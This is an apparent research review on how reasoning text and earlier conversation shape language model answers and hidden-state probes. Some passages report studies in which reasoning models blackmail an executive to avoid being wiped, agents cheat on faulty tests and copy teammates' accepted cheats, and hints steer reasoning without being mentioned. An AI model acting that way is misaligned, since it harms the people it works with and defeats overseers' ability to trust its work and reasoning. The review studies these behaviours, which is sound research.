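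Both rankings make sense. Once the model has decided to convert the number, it will almost always do the arithmetic, so a calculation can be essential to the answer and still score near zero, as it can on Du and colleagues' measure. The ranking shows where the solution could have gone another way. The evidence is narrow because the main analysis used ten problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time.

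As a check on resampling, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results of the two methods correlated only weakly, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, since blocking attention measures only the direct influence of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes influence through the sentences in between.

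### Ideas that return after deletion

A model may also write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing, and called the number of rounds the idea's resilience. They then measured the idea's importance using only runs in which it never came back.

One experiment used a fictional scenario in which a company plans to wipe an AI email assistant, and the assistant learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed the executive. It took one to four rounds to remove statements about self-preservation from their reasoning, and removing them hardly changed how often the models did so. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect.

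The method partly accounts for the result for plans, because a run in which the model never again considers threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever caused the model to drop the idea. The result for self-preservation is more informative because nothing in the method forces the effect to be small. Macar and colleagues present it as a null finding and add that a motive could still influence a model without appearing in the text.

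Researchers tried to discourage a model from blackmail by inserting sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar ideas into its reasoning. Some of the sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, the researchers sampled many continuations from the model at the point of insertion and kept those that expressed the intended idea. These sampled sentences sometimes eliminated the blackmail entirely, while the others had effects close to zero.

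The model has no record of who wrote a sentence. If a researcher typed the same words the model would have sampled, the context and the probabilities of everything that followed would be identical. The advantage of resampling must therefore come from which sentences it selects. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" can fit badly with the text before it, and the model may continue as if it were not there, whereas a sampled "However, that's speculative" addresses the specific plan the model has just described. A weak effect from a handwritten edit may show only that the edit fit poorly, not that the model disregards expressions of doubt.

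Sampled sentences didn't have this advantage everywhere. In the blackmail scenario, 11 per cent of sampled sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines, compared with 25 per cent of handwritten ones. But on maths problems, the figures were 32 per cent for sampled sentences and 9 per cent for handwritten ones. A correction to a calculation probably depends less on the surrounding text than an objection to a plan does.

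Macar and colleagues also studied hints that don't appear in the reasoning. They took 40 questions on which a hint giving a professor's opinion made a model more likely to choose a wrong option. For each question, they picked one reasoning text that ended in that option without mentioning the professor, and pasted growing portions of it after the same question with the hint removed. The more of the text they included, the more often the model chose the wrong option, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had seen the hint.

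They call this nudged reasoning, in which a hint slightly biases many small choices about what to write. The result supports Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a text can transmit a hint's influence without reporting it. However, they pasted only texts that had ended in the wrong option. Texts that reached the same option without a hint might have had a similar effect, and comparing the two would show how much the hint contributed.

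When Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant, changing only the name on the CV changed which considerations it wrote down. These differences statistically accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap in interview decisions between names typical of Black women and names typical of white men, although the relationship was significant for only five of the eight CVs.

### Deleting older reasoning on the same problem

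A model may no longer need the text of an early reasoning step once it has used that step. Aghajohari and colleagues tested this with a method called Delethink. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens, and the software then deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. The model continues for another 4,000 tokens, and the process repeats. Five rounds allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning, with never more than about 8,000 in the model's context.

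Each time the software deletes reasoning, it also clears the KV cache, and the model computes new hidden states for the remaining text. The model therefore loses any information about the deleted reasoning that was stored only in the old states.

Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 still performed well without special training. The table compares their accuracy with that of ordinary reasoning of up to 32,000 tokens.

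| Model size | AIME 2024, ordinary | AIME 2024, Delethink | GPQA-Diamond, ordinary | GPQA-Diamond, Delethink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 37.2% | 33.9% | 34.6% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% | 64.1% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% | 71.8% | 55.6% | 57.5% |

The gains on AIME do not necessarily mean that forgetting helps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped improving at about 32,000 tokens with ordinary reasoning, but its accuracy kept rising beyond that with Delethink. The comparison also provides little evidence about problems a model solves within 8,000 tokens, because Delethink deletes nothing from those solutions.

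With the same 8,000-token limit, these models were about as accurate when the software carried over only the last 1,000 tokens as when it carried over the last 7,000. A thousand tokens is two or three textbook pages, based on Aghajohari and colleagues' estimate that 8,000 tokens fill about 20. However, Qwen3-30B-A3B needed more carried-over text on AIME and on programming problems, and it and GPT-OSS 120B came closest to their ordinary accuracy with a 16,000-token limit. With a 2,000-token limit, the DeepSeek models rarely finished.

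Deleting older reasoning text does more harm when a problem still depends on all the earlier results, as a large crossword does. On 7 by 7 grids, the two larger models did about as well with Delethink as without it. On 14 by 14 grids they did worse, because a solver needs all the words found so far and may not have copied them into the part that survives. In a long calculation, the latest result can replace everything that led to it, as each line did in the example of the five cups.

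Reasoning can help a model even after it is deleted, because it shapes the text that replaces it. Aghajohari and colleagues trained the smallest model to reason with 24,000 tokens in total, with older reasoning deleted along the way. It matched or beat a model with ordinary training and the same total. A model trained to use only 8,000 tokens in total scored 5.5 points lower than the model whose reasoning was deleted, even though both saw about the same amount of text at once.

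InftyThink, a related method that *InftyThink+* (2026) compares with Delethink, has the model summarize its reasoning and continue from the summary. A summary may be better to keep than the last few thousand tokens.

### Deleting reasoning between turns and tool calls

Chat software makes a similar cut when it drops a model's reasoning between turns. If the visible reply states the result, the model can use the reply in place of the dropped reasoning. This is consistent with OpenAI's rule for gpt-oss, which is to keep old reasoning only around tool calls.

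A tool call usually interrupts unfinished reasoning. Suppose a model planning a trip rules out flying because the airport is closed, then searches for train times. The search request contains nothing about the airport, so if the software deletes the reasoning before the results arrive, the model may suggest a flight or have to work out again why it was looking at trains.

How much harm it does to remove reasoning text depends on whether the model can recover the deleted information. In Baldelli and colleagues' hangman games, the model could not recover the secret word because it appeared only in the reasoning. Deleting a calculation does less harm because the model can usually redo it from the question, though this takes extra tokens and may introduce a mistake.

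### Content and presence

The clearest evidence that reasoning text must be meaningful to improve accuracy comes from scrambling it. He and colleagues shuffled the tokens of finished solutions, which kept the same tokens and length. Accuracy fell to the level of an empty text, which was zero on AIME and 33 per cent on MATH-500, although 33 to 45 per cent of the scrambled texts still contained the right answer. They argue that the model would have to put the tokens back in order, which takes too many serial steps for a single pass. A simpler explanation is that the words identifying a number as the answer were no longer next to it.

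Shuffling whole sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The order of the steps may still have mattered when the model wrote them. A finished solution normally contains a sentence that states the answer, so the model only has to find that sentence in the shuffled text. The result also makes Basu and Chakraborty's figure for DeepSeek-R1 on maths harder to accept. Related models largely kept their accuracy when the sentences were shuffled, so it would be surprising if removing just one sentence changed more than 90 per cent of answers.

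Reasoning text can also change an answer that the model could have reached without it, as wrong reasoning did on questions about anachronisms in Cox and colleagues' study. The content of the steps therefore affects the answer most when the model must respond immediately. When the model can keep reasoning and still has the question in its context, it often corrects a wrong step, but it cannot recover a fact that appeared only in the deleted text.

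## How much earlier conversation changes the reply

A reply can depend on the user's earlier messages and on the model's own earlier replies. Tannenbaum gives an invented example. A user asks for a light laptop for travel, adds that it should cost under $900 and run Linux well, and then writes "Not that one. Which is better?" The budget appears only in an earlier user message, while "that one" refers to a laptop in the model's reply. With the whole history, a model can apply the budget and identify the rejected laptop, but it might also stay too close to the recommendation the user just rejected.

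In longer chats, more of the user's request appears only in earlier messages. Tannenbaum found that in more than 70 per cent of conversations with at least five user messages, the last message omitted some earlier part of the request. Tannenbaum did not run any model, so these figures measure how often a reply could depend on the history, not how often it does.

### One instruction spread over several messages

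Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same information either in one message or in pieces over several messages. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and in later messages mentions Jay's sister, his speed, the target of 60 and the melting. Another language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn.

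"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including maths, programming and database queries, and found that scores fell by an average of 39 per cent when an instruction was split across several messages instead of given in one. The paper also reports average scores of 90 per cent for single messages and 65 per cent for split ones, a relative drop of only 28 per cent, so the 39 per cent figure probably averages the relative drops of separate models and tasks. Scores fell even when the instruction was split across just two messages. The models could often still solve the problem, but less consistently. Their best runs were only slightly worse than with single messages, while the gap between their best and worst runs grew a lot.

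Rewording could have caused some of the drop, so Laban and colleagues also listed all the pieces in a single message. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used the same control on school maths with five open models. When the models got the list, their accuracy was within 2.5 points of their accuracy on the original problem, but it was 21 to 28 points lower when the pieces arrived one at a time, so the drop came from the conversation itself.

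*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and 627 instructions from the same benchmark. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Drop when the instruction is split |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .137 |
| Grok 4.5 | .164 |
| GPT-4o | .193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .211 |
| Qwen3-14B | .224 |

Models still do worse when an instruction is split across messages, though the two newest lost the least. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so doing well on a single message does not guarantee doing well in conversation. Splitting the instruction hurt all five models on database queries and calls to software tools but made little difference to summaries.

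### Suggestions that arrive one at a time

A user can also raise possible answers one by one. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 models on clinical multiple-choice questions. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong option. In each later message, the user proposed another wrong option and asked whether the model wanted to keep its answer or switch. A model got credit only if it never switched.

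On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the models averaged 57.4 per cent when they received all the options at once and 41.0 per cent at the end of the conversation. The versions of Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters account for more than half of that fall. Each scored about 6 per cent at the end on MedQA and 13 per cent on the other two sets, roughly what they would score by tossing a coin for each of the four decisions on MedQA and three on the other sets. These models may have mishandled the stick-or-switch format rather than given in to the user. Without them, the average fall is about 7.5 points. GPT-5.2 lost between 0.8 and 2.5 points.

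GPT-5.2 did worse when every option was wrong, keeping the correct response, "None of the above", until the end on only 49 to 70 per cent of questions. Guo and colleagues report a fall of 21 to 35 points, but its true size is unclear because, for all 17 models, the starting figures in their table are identical to the accuracies on questions that did have a right answer. When GPT-5.2 had first chosen "None of the above" and the user then proposed an answer, it accepted the right answer in 89 to 93 per cent of cases but a wrong one in only 4 to 21 per cent.

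Each new suggestion came in the latest message, so these results mostly concern how models respond to what the user has just written. To measure the effect of the history, researchers would need to present the last suggestion with and without the earlier ones.

### Real conversations with most of the history removed

Unlike split instructions, which are built so that the model needs every message, real chats often contain messages it can do without. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds, on subjects such as coding, medicine and creative writing. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each message after the first with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then judged which reply was better and which stayed closer to the topic.

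The table shows how many models did about as well with the reduced history as with the full one. The test is lenient because it allows a gap of up to ten percentage points between the two confidence intervals.

| What the model received besides the latest message | Comparable quality | Comparable focus |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
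| Only the previous message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries and the previous exchange alone did well while using roughly an eighth of the context. Deleting everything clearly did harm.

One reason is that many messages don't need the history. GPT-5 classified 36.4 per cent of later messages as new requests that a model could answer from the message alone, such as a request to describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film. Another 30.5 per cent gave specific feedback on an earlier reply, for example to use Python instead of Java. The remaining 33.1 per cent referred back to the conversation without giving specific feedback, as in "Reflect on your response".

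These figures are compatible with Tannenbaum's finding that nearly half of last messages omit something. Tannenbaum used keyword rules to detect elements such as budgets and comparisons, and an element missing from the last message may no longer matter. If a user sets a budget for a laptop and later asks about a film, the last message omits the budget, but the reply doesn't depend on it.

Huang and colleagues' results also concern quality, but two equally good replies can be quite different. When summaries replaced the full replies in the history, the median response was about 25 per cent shorter. The full history therefore changed what the models wrote, even where the judge found no benefit from it.

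### The user's messages and the model's own

The third row of the table comes closest to separating the user's part of the history from the assistant's, because it keeps all the user's messages and removes all the assistant's replies. Quality fell in three of the four models. But the assistant replies in these chats came from the original logs, so the models were mostly continuing other models' conversations.

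Huang and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in which each model's history contained its own earlier replies. GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model then did better without those replies, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them. The effect may also depend on how good the earlier replies were.

Earlier replies can make later ones worse when the model reuses material from them. In one chat, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for code using a different method, t-SNE. The model reused a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when the old reply was removed from its context. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. An automatic classifier found it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies, or about 14 per cent. Most often, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier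 reply although the user had asked for something else.

To check whether long histories in general caused the problem, the researchers regenerated 96 of the affected replies after replacing all the earlier assistant text with unrelated text of the same length. The classifier found no pollution in the new replies. This rules out length as the main cause, but the result was likely anyway, because a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply that is no longer in its context. The test shows that the content of the old replies caused these particular errors, but not whether those replies did more harm than good overall.

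### Replaying a conversation without the model's replies

Li and colleagues used the split instructions to test the overall effect of the assistant's earlier replies. In completed conversations, they left the user's messages unchanged and replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final answer. Any systematic change in the score must therefore come from the missing replies or from the word that replaced them.

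Removing the models' own replies raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from .550 to .577, a gain of .027 (95 per cent confidence interval .013 to .041). Splitting the instruction had lowered the five models' scores by an average of .186, so removing the replies recovered only about a seventh of that loss.

The small average combines large effects in opposite directions. On tool calls, removing the replies raised the score by .223, and all five models benefited. On programming, it lowered the score by .133, perhaps because an earlier reply often contains code that the model can extend. DeepSeek V3.2 lost .149 across all tasks, while the other four models gained. On tasks with right and wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because a model can answer differently when run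 again. This variation doesn't bias the overall average, since Li and colleagues did not select these conversations by their outcome.

Replacing the replies also made the history much shorter, which might have raised scores by itself. On a smaller set of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by .068 with the long replacements and by .069 with the short ones, so length seems to have made little difference. However, the long replacements matched the originals in words, not tokens, and for Qwen3-14B the token counts still differed substantially.

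The replacement text may itself have affected the output. A model with several one-word assistant turns in its context may continue the pattern and write a very short final answer. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by adding an instruction that explained the placeholders. Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed, so the experiment also can't show what a real user would have done. Someone who received only "Acknowledged" might have asked a question or restated the problem.

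### Editing one reply at a time

Removing every reply doesn't show which one did the damage. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues therefore changed one reply at a time. They

1. kept the conversation up to a chosen reply;
2. replaced that reply with "Acknowledged";
3. sent the user's remaining messages as before, while the model wrote new replies to them;
4. compared the final score with the original one.

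At least one edit improved the result in 63.7 per cent of 237 conversations in which a model had done worse with the split instruction than with the complete one.

That figure is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations than it seems. On tasks with right and wrong answers, Li and colleagues chose only conversations that had ended in failure, on problems the model had solved from a single message, so the score could not fall. Each conversation also had about six replies to edit, and an improvement from any one edit was enough. If generating the rest of the conversation again, with no edit, fixed a failure 15 per cent of the time, six independent attempts would produce at least one success in about 62 per cent of conversations (1 − 0.85⁶).

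The 15 per cent figure is invented, but the models' answers did vary between runs, even with greedy decoding. When Li and colleagues repeated the most influential edit in 60 conversations, it had the same kind of effect in all three runs in only 43 of them.

A better estimate comes from a control in which the model regenerated everything after the chosen reply but the reply itself stayed:

net effect = score with the reply replaced − score with the reply kept

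Both scores come from new runs, so chance improvements should affect them equally. Over 219 edits to 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the net effect averaged .085, with a confidence interval from .027 to .154. The edit helped in 57 cases, made no difference in 127 and did harm in 35, so individual replies can change the final answer, but most did not, and some replies were useful. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on its effect, so dropping the oldest turns would not reliably remove harmful replies.

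### Why models do worse when instructions are split

Laban and colleagues blame premature answers. The models they tested tended to give long, complete solutions before the user had supplied all the facts, filling the gaps with assumptions and relying on them later. After the first message about Jay, for example, a model might assume that he needs 100 snowballs and still be using that number several turns later.

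Li and colleagues' replay removes these early answers. It helped a lot on tool calls, which fits the explanation, but most of the average drop remained. Huang and colleagues similarly found that removing assistant replies from split maths problems recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The facts are still scattered over several user messages, which alone may make the problem harder.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that models misread what the user wants. In their view, guessing early is a reasonable way to be helpful, but problems arise when the user responds to a wrong guess by only adding another fact. The user means to reject the guess, but the model takes the lack of an objection as approval.

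The test used a mediator, a language model that rewrites the whole conversation as one clear request and passes it to the model that answers. The table shows GPT-5.2's accuracy.

| Task | Complete instruction | Split | Split, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 83.2% | 39.4% | 69.1% |
| Database queries | 96.3% | 49.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool calls | 90.2% | 35.6% | 76.2% |
| Maths | 94.5% | 69.6% | 80.6% |

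Rewriting recovered a little over half of the loss. Forgetting does not seem to be the main problem, because a memory system that retrieved earlier facts raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 56.5 per cent, while the mediator raised it to 73.9 per cent.

But the mediator also gathers the scattered facts, and the answering model receives the rewritten request in place of the conversation. One of the rules generated by Liu and colleagues' system requires the mediator to use only what the user provided and ignore the assistant's responses. The improvement could therefore come from removing bad early answers or from putting the facts together, not only from a better reading of the user's intent.

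Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem, because users leave out information that the model needs. This may be true of real users, but it doesn't explain the drop in these experiments, because by the last message the split conversation contains all the information in the complete instruction.

Chen and colleagues' training results contradict the claim more directly. The researchers first trained models on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail until it has enough information. Then they had each model hold a conversation with the facts split across several messages, and trained it to give its final answer with the same token probabilities as when it received all the facts in one message. Those target probabilities came from the model itself, not a stronger one. The table gives accuracy on school maths.

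| Model | All facts in one message | Split, before training | Split, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

After training, the models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their original single-message accuracy. They already had the ability but had not learned to use it in this kind of conversation. Extra practice at maths can't explain the improvement, because accuracy on single messages hardly rose and in some models fell. Simply telling the models to wait for all the information barely helped and sometimes made things worse.

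The two training stages also give a rough idea of how much premature answers matter. For Llama 3.1 8B, learning to wait raised accuracy from 44.7 to 55.6 per cent, closing about two-fifths of the gap, and the second stage closed the rest. The split is inexact because the model sometimes waited too long after the first stage. Like the replay experiments, though, the results suggest that early answers cause part of the problem and that models also have trouble combining facts from several messages. Chen and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so we don't yet know whether the same training would close the gap in the strongest models.

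### Text written by other agents

When AI agents work as a team, each one's context can also include text that other agents wrote. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied this using programming problems with a faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong value the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

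When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where software marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of those that found an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that found only honest work.

Vaid then planted records and changed one feature at a time. All 84 agents cheated when the record presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when it presented the same code as the agent's own earlier attempt. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96 to 68 per cent, although the code was still there to copy.

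Other agents' text could also discourage cheating. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record.

To test whether the influence lasted, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Some agents continued in the same conversation, and in other cases a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

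| First problem | Cheated on the second, same conversation | Cheated on the second, fresh agent with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Record showed an accepted cheat | 70% | 39% |
| Record was empty | 32% | 32% |

Removing the conversation eliminated most of the effect, so the notes evidently carried over little of whatever had made the agents cheat. But the full conversation contained both the teammate's cheat and, usually, the agent's own, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the agents to cheat again. The effect was also absent in networks of 256 agents with unlabelled submissions, where cheating spread on the first problem but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

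Models also differ in how they respond to earlier conversation. When the conversation history contained a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated.

### A new chat for every question

In most of these experiments, the history held facts or examples relevant to the task. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, asked whether history also shapes how models describe themselves. They interviewed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini in 200 sessions, either as therapy clients or for an autobiography. Half of the sessions kept all the questions in one conversation, and the other half started a new chat for each question. Coders who did not know which format was used counted themes such as punishment during training, constraint and fear of replacement.

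On average, the history made little difference. The continuous sessions contained 0.13 standard deviations more of these themes (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). Khadangi and colleagues conclude that history strengthens the pattern but does not create it, noting that the first answers contained an average of 2.33 themes in both conditions. The two conditions should match there, since the first question has no history before it, but the average does show that the models produce such themes without any earlier conversation.

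The number of themes per answer then rose by 0.044 with each question when the conversation continued, and fell by 0.037 when each question began a new conversation. By the tenth question, these trends add up to a difference of about 0.7 themes. The session average hides much of this difference because it includes the early questions, when there was little history to affect the answers.

The models also differed. On the first interview question after a change of topic, ChatGPT and Grok each produced more of the themes with the whole conversation in context than in a new chat, by almost a full standard deviation. Gemini produced about the same number in both conditions.

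## What changes inside the model over a conversation

Hidden states depend on everything in the context, so a conversation that changes the reply must also change them. How they change matters to anyone who reads or edits them, because researchers usually find probes and steering vectors using short, isolated questions. A probe or steering vector found this way works in a long chat only if its direction still corresponds to the same thing.

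### Finding a direction for factual answers

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the answer token to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. Supplying both answers let them see how the model represents an answer it would not have given.

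Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, with higher scores for answers it classes as factual. If a⁺ is the right answer and a⁻ the wrong one, the margin is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

summed over the questions. Suppose "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2 after a conversation, it subtracts 3, because the probe now rates the wrong answer as more factual.

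In a scripted three-turn conversation, the user announced that it was opposite day and the assistant gave false answers to two questions, for example that the Earth is larger than the sun. On other basic science questions, the margin then went from positive to negative and the model's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent. The probe may therefore have learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the factual one.

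*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains why the training data can't show whether a probe tracks the true answer or the expected one. If the model is supposed to be truthful in every training example, the two answers are always the same. They differ only when the model is supposed to answer falsely. On yes-or-no questions in that setting, the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUC of 0.1 for the true answer has an AUC of 0.9 for the expected one. A below-chance score for the true answer therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the information about which answer is true.

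Lampinen and colleagues responded by adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, still labelled by factual accuracy. A probe that tracked only the expected answer would fail on these. The new probe is therefore much more likely to measure factuality, although some other property could still coincide with it in both settings.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

They then used the new probe on two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had written neither of them. In both cases the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

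| Questions | No history | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret, because people disagree about whether language models have experiences, and "accuracy" on those questions depends on the researchers' labels. The fall on identity questions after the same conversation is less of an exception than it seems, because the assistant had just claimed to be a god.

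It made little difference who had written the assistant's side. The margin reversed again when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could. Openly fictional stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious. But each story was a single reply to a request for fiction, whereas in the conversations the assistant made its claims directly, over several turns. Either the label of fiction or the lack of repeated first-person claims could explain the smaller effect.

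The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The study covers only a few conversations because each one needs its own set of questions.

### Using a probe or steering vector in later turns

Lampinen and colleagues read these hidden states after the answer was in place, so the reversal doesn't show that the states caused the model's answers. To test causation, they found another direction at the token before the answer and steered the model along it. With no history, this made the model more likely to answer "yes" on both sets of questions. The same steering produced more "no" answers after the chakras conversation, but still produced more "yes" answers after the consciousness conversation. A steering vector that keeps its effect in one long conversation can therefore have the opposite effect in another.

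A relevant passage in the context can change the direction that separates true from false completions in a model's hidden states. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) takes the difference between the hidden states that precede a true and a false completion, with and without the passage, and measures the angle between the two differences. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the differences were almost at right angles in the early layers and closer together in the middle layers, but never pointed in exactly the same direction. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. If the angle is θ, a vector found without the passage has only cos θ of its length along the direction that applies with the passage, which is half at 60 degrees.

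A probe can also become misleading when the conversation stays on one simple question. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to recognise correct first answers to short factual questions, then applied the same probe after the user sent another message. When the user only asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, 81 wrong answers stayed wrong, but the probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions involved. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. Anyone using the score as a sign of correctness would have trusted the repeated errors more than the original ones. Results from Llama 3 8B gave the pattern some support, but it did not hold on new questions in four other models.

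Steering can weaken over a conversation even if the vector's direction keeps its meaning. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B in which researchers chose the steering settings on the first turn. With a method that adds a fixed vector, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the intended concept fell from 36 to 10 per cent because the model began repeating itself. With instructions in a system prompt, the share fell from 91 to 71 per cent.

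### Refusals that follow refusals

In all these cases the researchers chose a direction and tracked it over a conversation. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) began instead with behaviour in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They looked for carryover effects, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it occurred in an earlier turn. They studied refusals, wrong answers to factual questions, and sycophancy, meaning deference to how sure or unsure the user sounded. They ran 100 conversations with each of three open models on each of six datasets.

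They treated a conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. Here there are two states, behaviour present and behaviour absent. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models are often expected to refuse, the average probabilities were:

| | Next reply is a refusal | Next reply is not |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
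| After a non-refusal | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the previous reply didn't help predict the next one, both rows would be the same and the trace would be 1. The excess of 0.57 is the difference between the chance of a refusal after a refusal (0.90) and after a non-refusal (0.33). In a chain like this, the difference is multiplied by 0.57 with each further turn, so it falls to 0.32 after two turns and 0.06 after five. Real conversations fit the chain only approximately, because replies two and three turns back also helped a little to predict the next one.

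Simhi and colleagues then compared the trace with a measure taken from hidden states. For each model and dataset, they averaged the hidden states at the first answer token over turns with the behaviour (h₊) and over turns without it (h₋), and computed the angle between the averages:

cos θ = h₊ · h₋ / (|h₊| |h₋|)

| Behaviour | Trace on its two datasets | Trace with questions shuffled | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
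| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 | 1.09 and 1.04 | 34–67° |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 and 1.14 | 1.12 and 1.06 | 15–28° |
| Wrong answers | 1.13 and 1.12 | 1.00 and 1.01 | 6–14° |

The mean trace was 1.31. The rank correlation between trace and angle was 0.78 across the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Simhi and colleagues call this a geometric trap, meaning that when the two kinds of hidden state lie far apart, the model tends to stay in the kind it is already in.

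Their own figures give reasons to doubt the trap. Shuffling the questions left the angles about the same but brought the mean trace down to 1.06, so a wide angle doesn't produce persistence by itself. They also expected a trapped model to turn only part of the way when its behaviour changed. It did turn only 77 per cent of the full angle on average, but it turned 94 per cent for refusals on SORRY-Bench, where persistence was strong, and least for wrong answers (48 to 71 per cent), where persistence was weak. Much of the correlation comes from refusal, which had both the largest angles and the largest traces. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, which would make the hidden states at the first answer token easy to tell apart whatever came before.

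### Similar questions or the influence of history

Simhi and colleagues ordered the questions so that each was as similar as possible to the one before. Neighbouring questions may therefore be about equally likely to draw a refusal, and this alone can push the trace above 1.

Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of requests on half the topics and 10 per cent on the other half. Suppose also that neighbouring requests always come from the same half and that earlier turns have no influence. The overall chance of a refusal is 0.5. The chance of two refusals in a row is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41, so the chance of a refusal after a refusal is 0.41 ÷ 0.5 = 0.82. The chance of a refusal after a non-refusal is 0.18, so the chance of another non-refusal is also 0.82. The trace is then 0.82 + 0.82 = 1.64, which is higher than on SORRY-Bench even though earlier turns have no influence.

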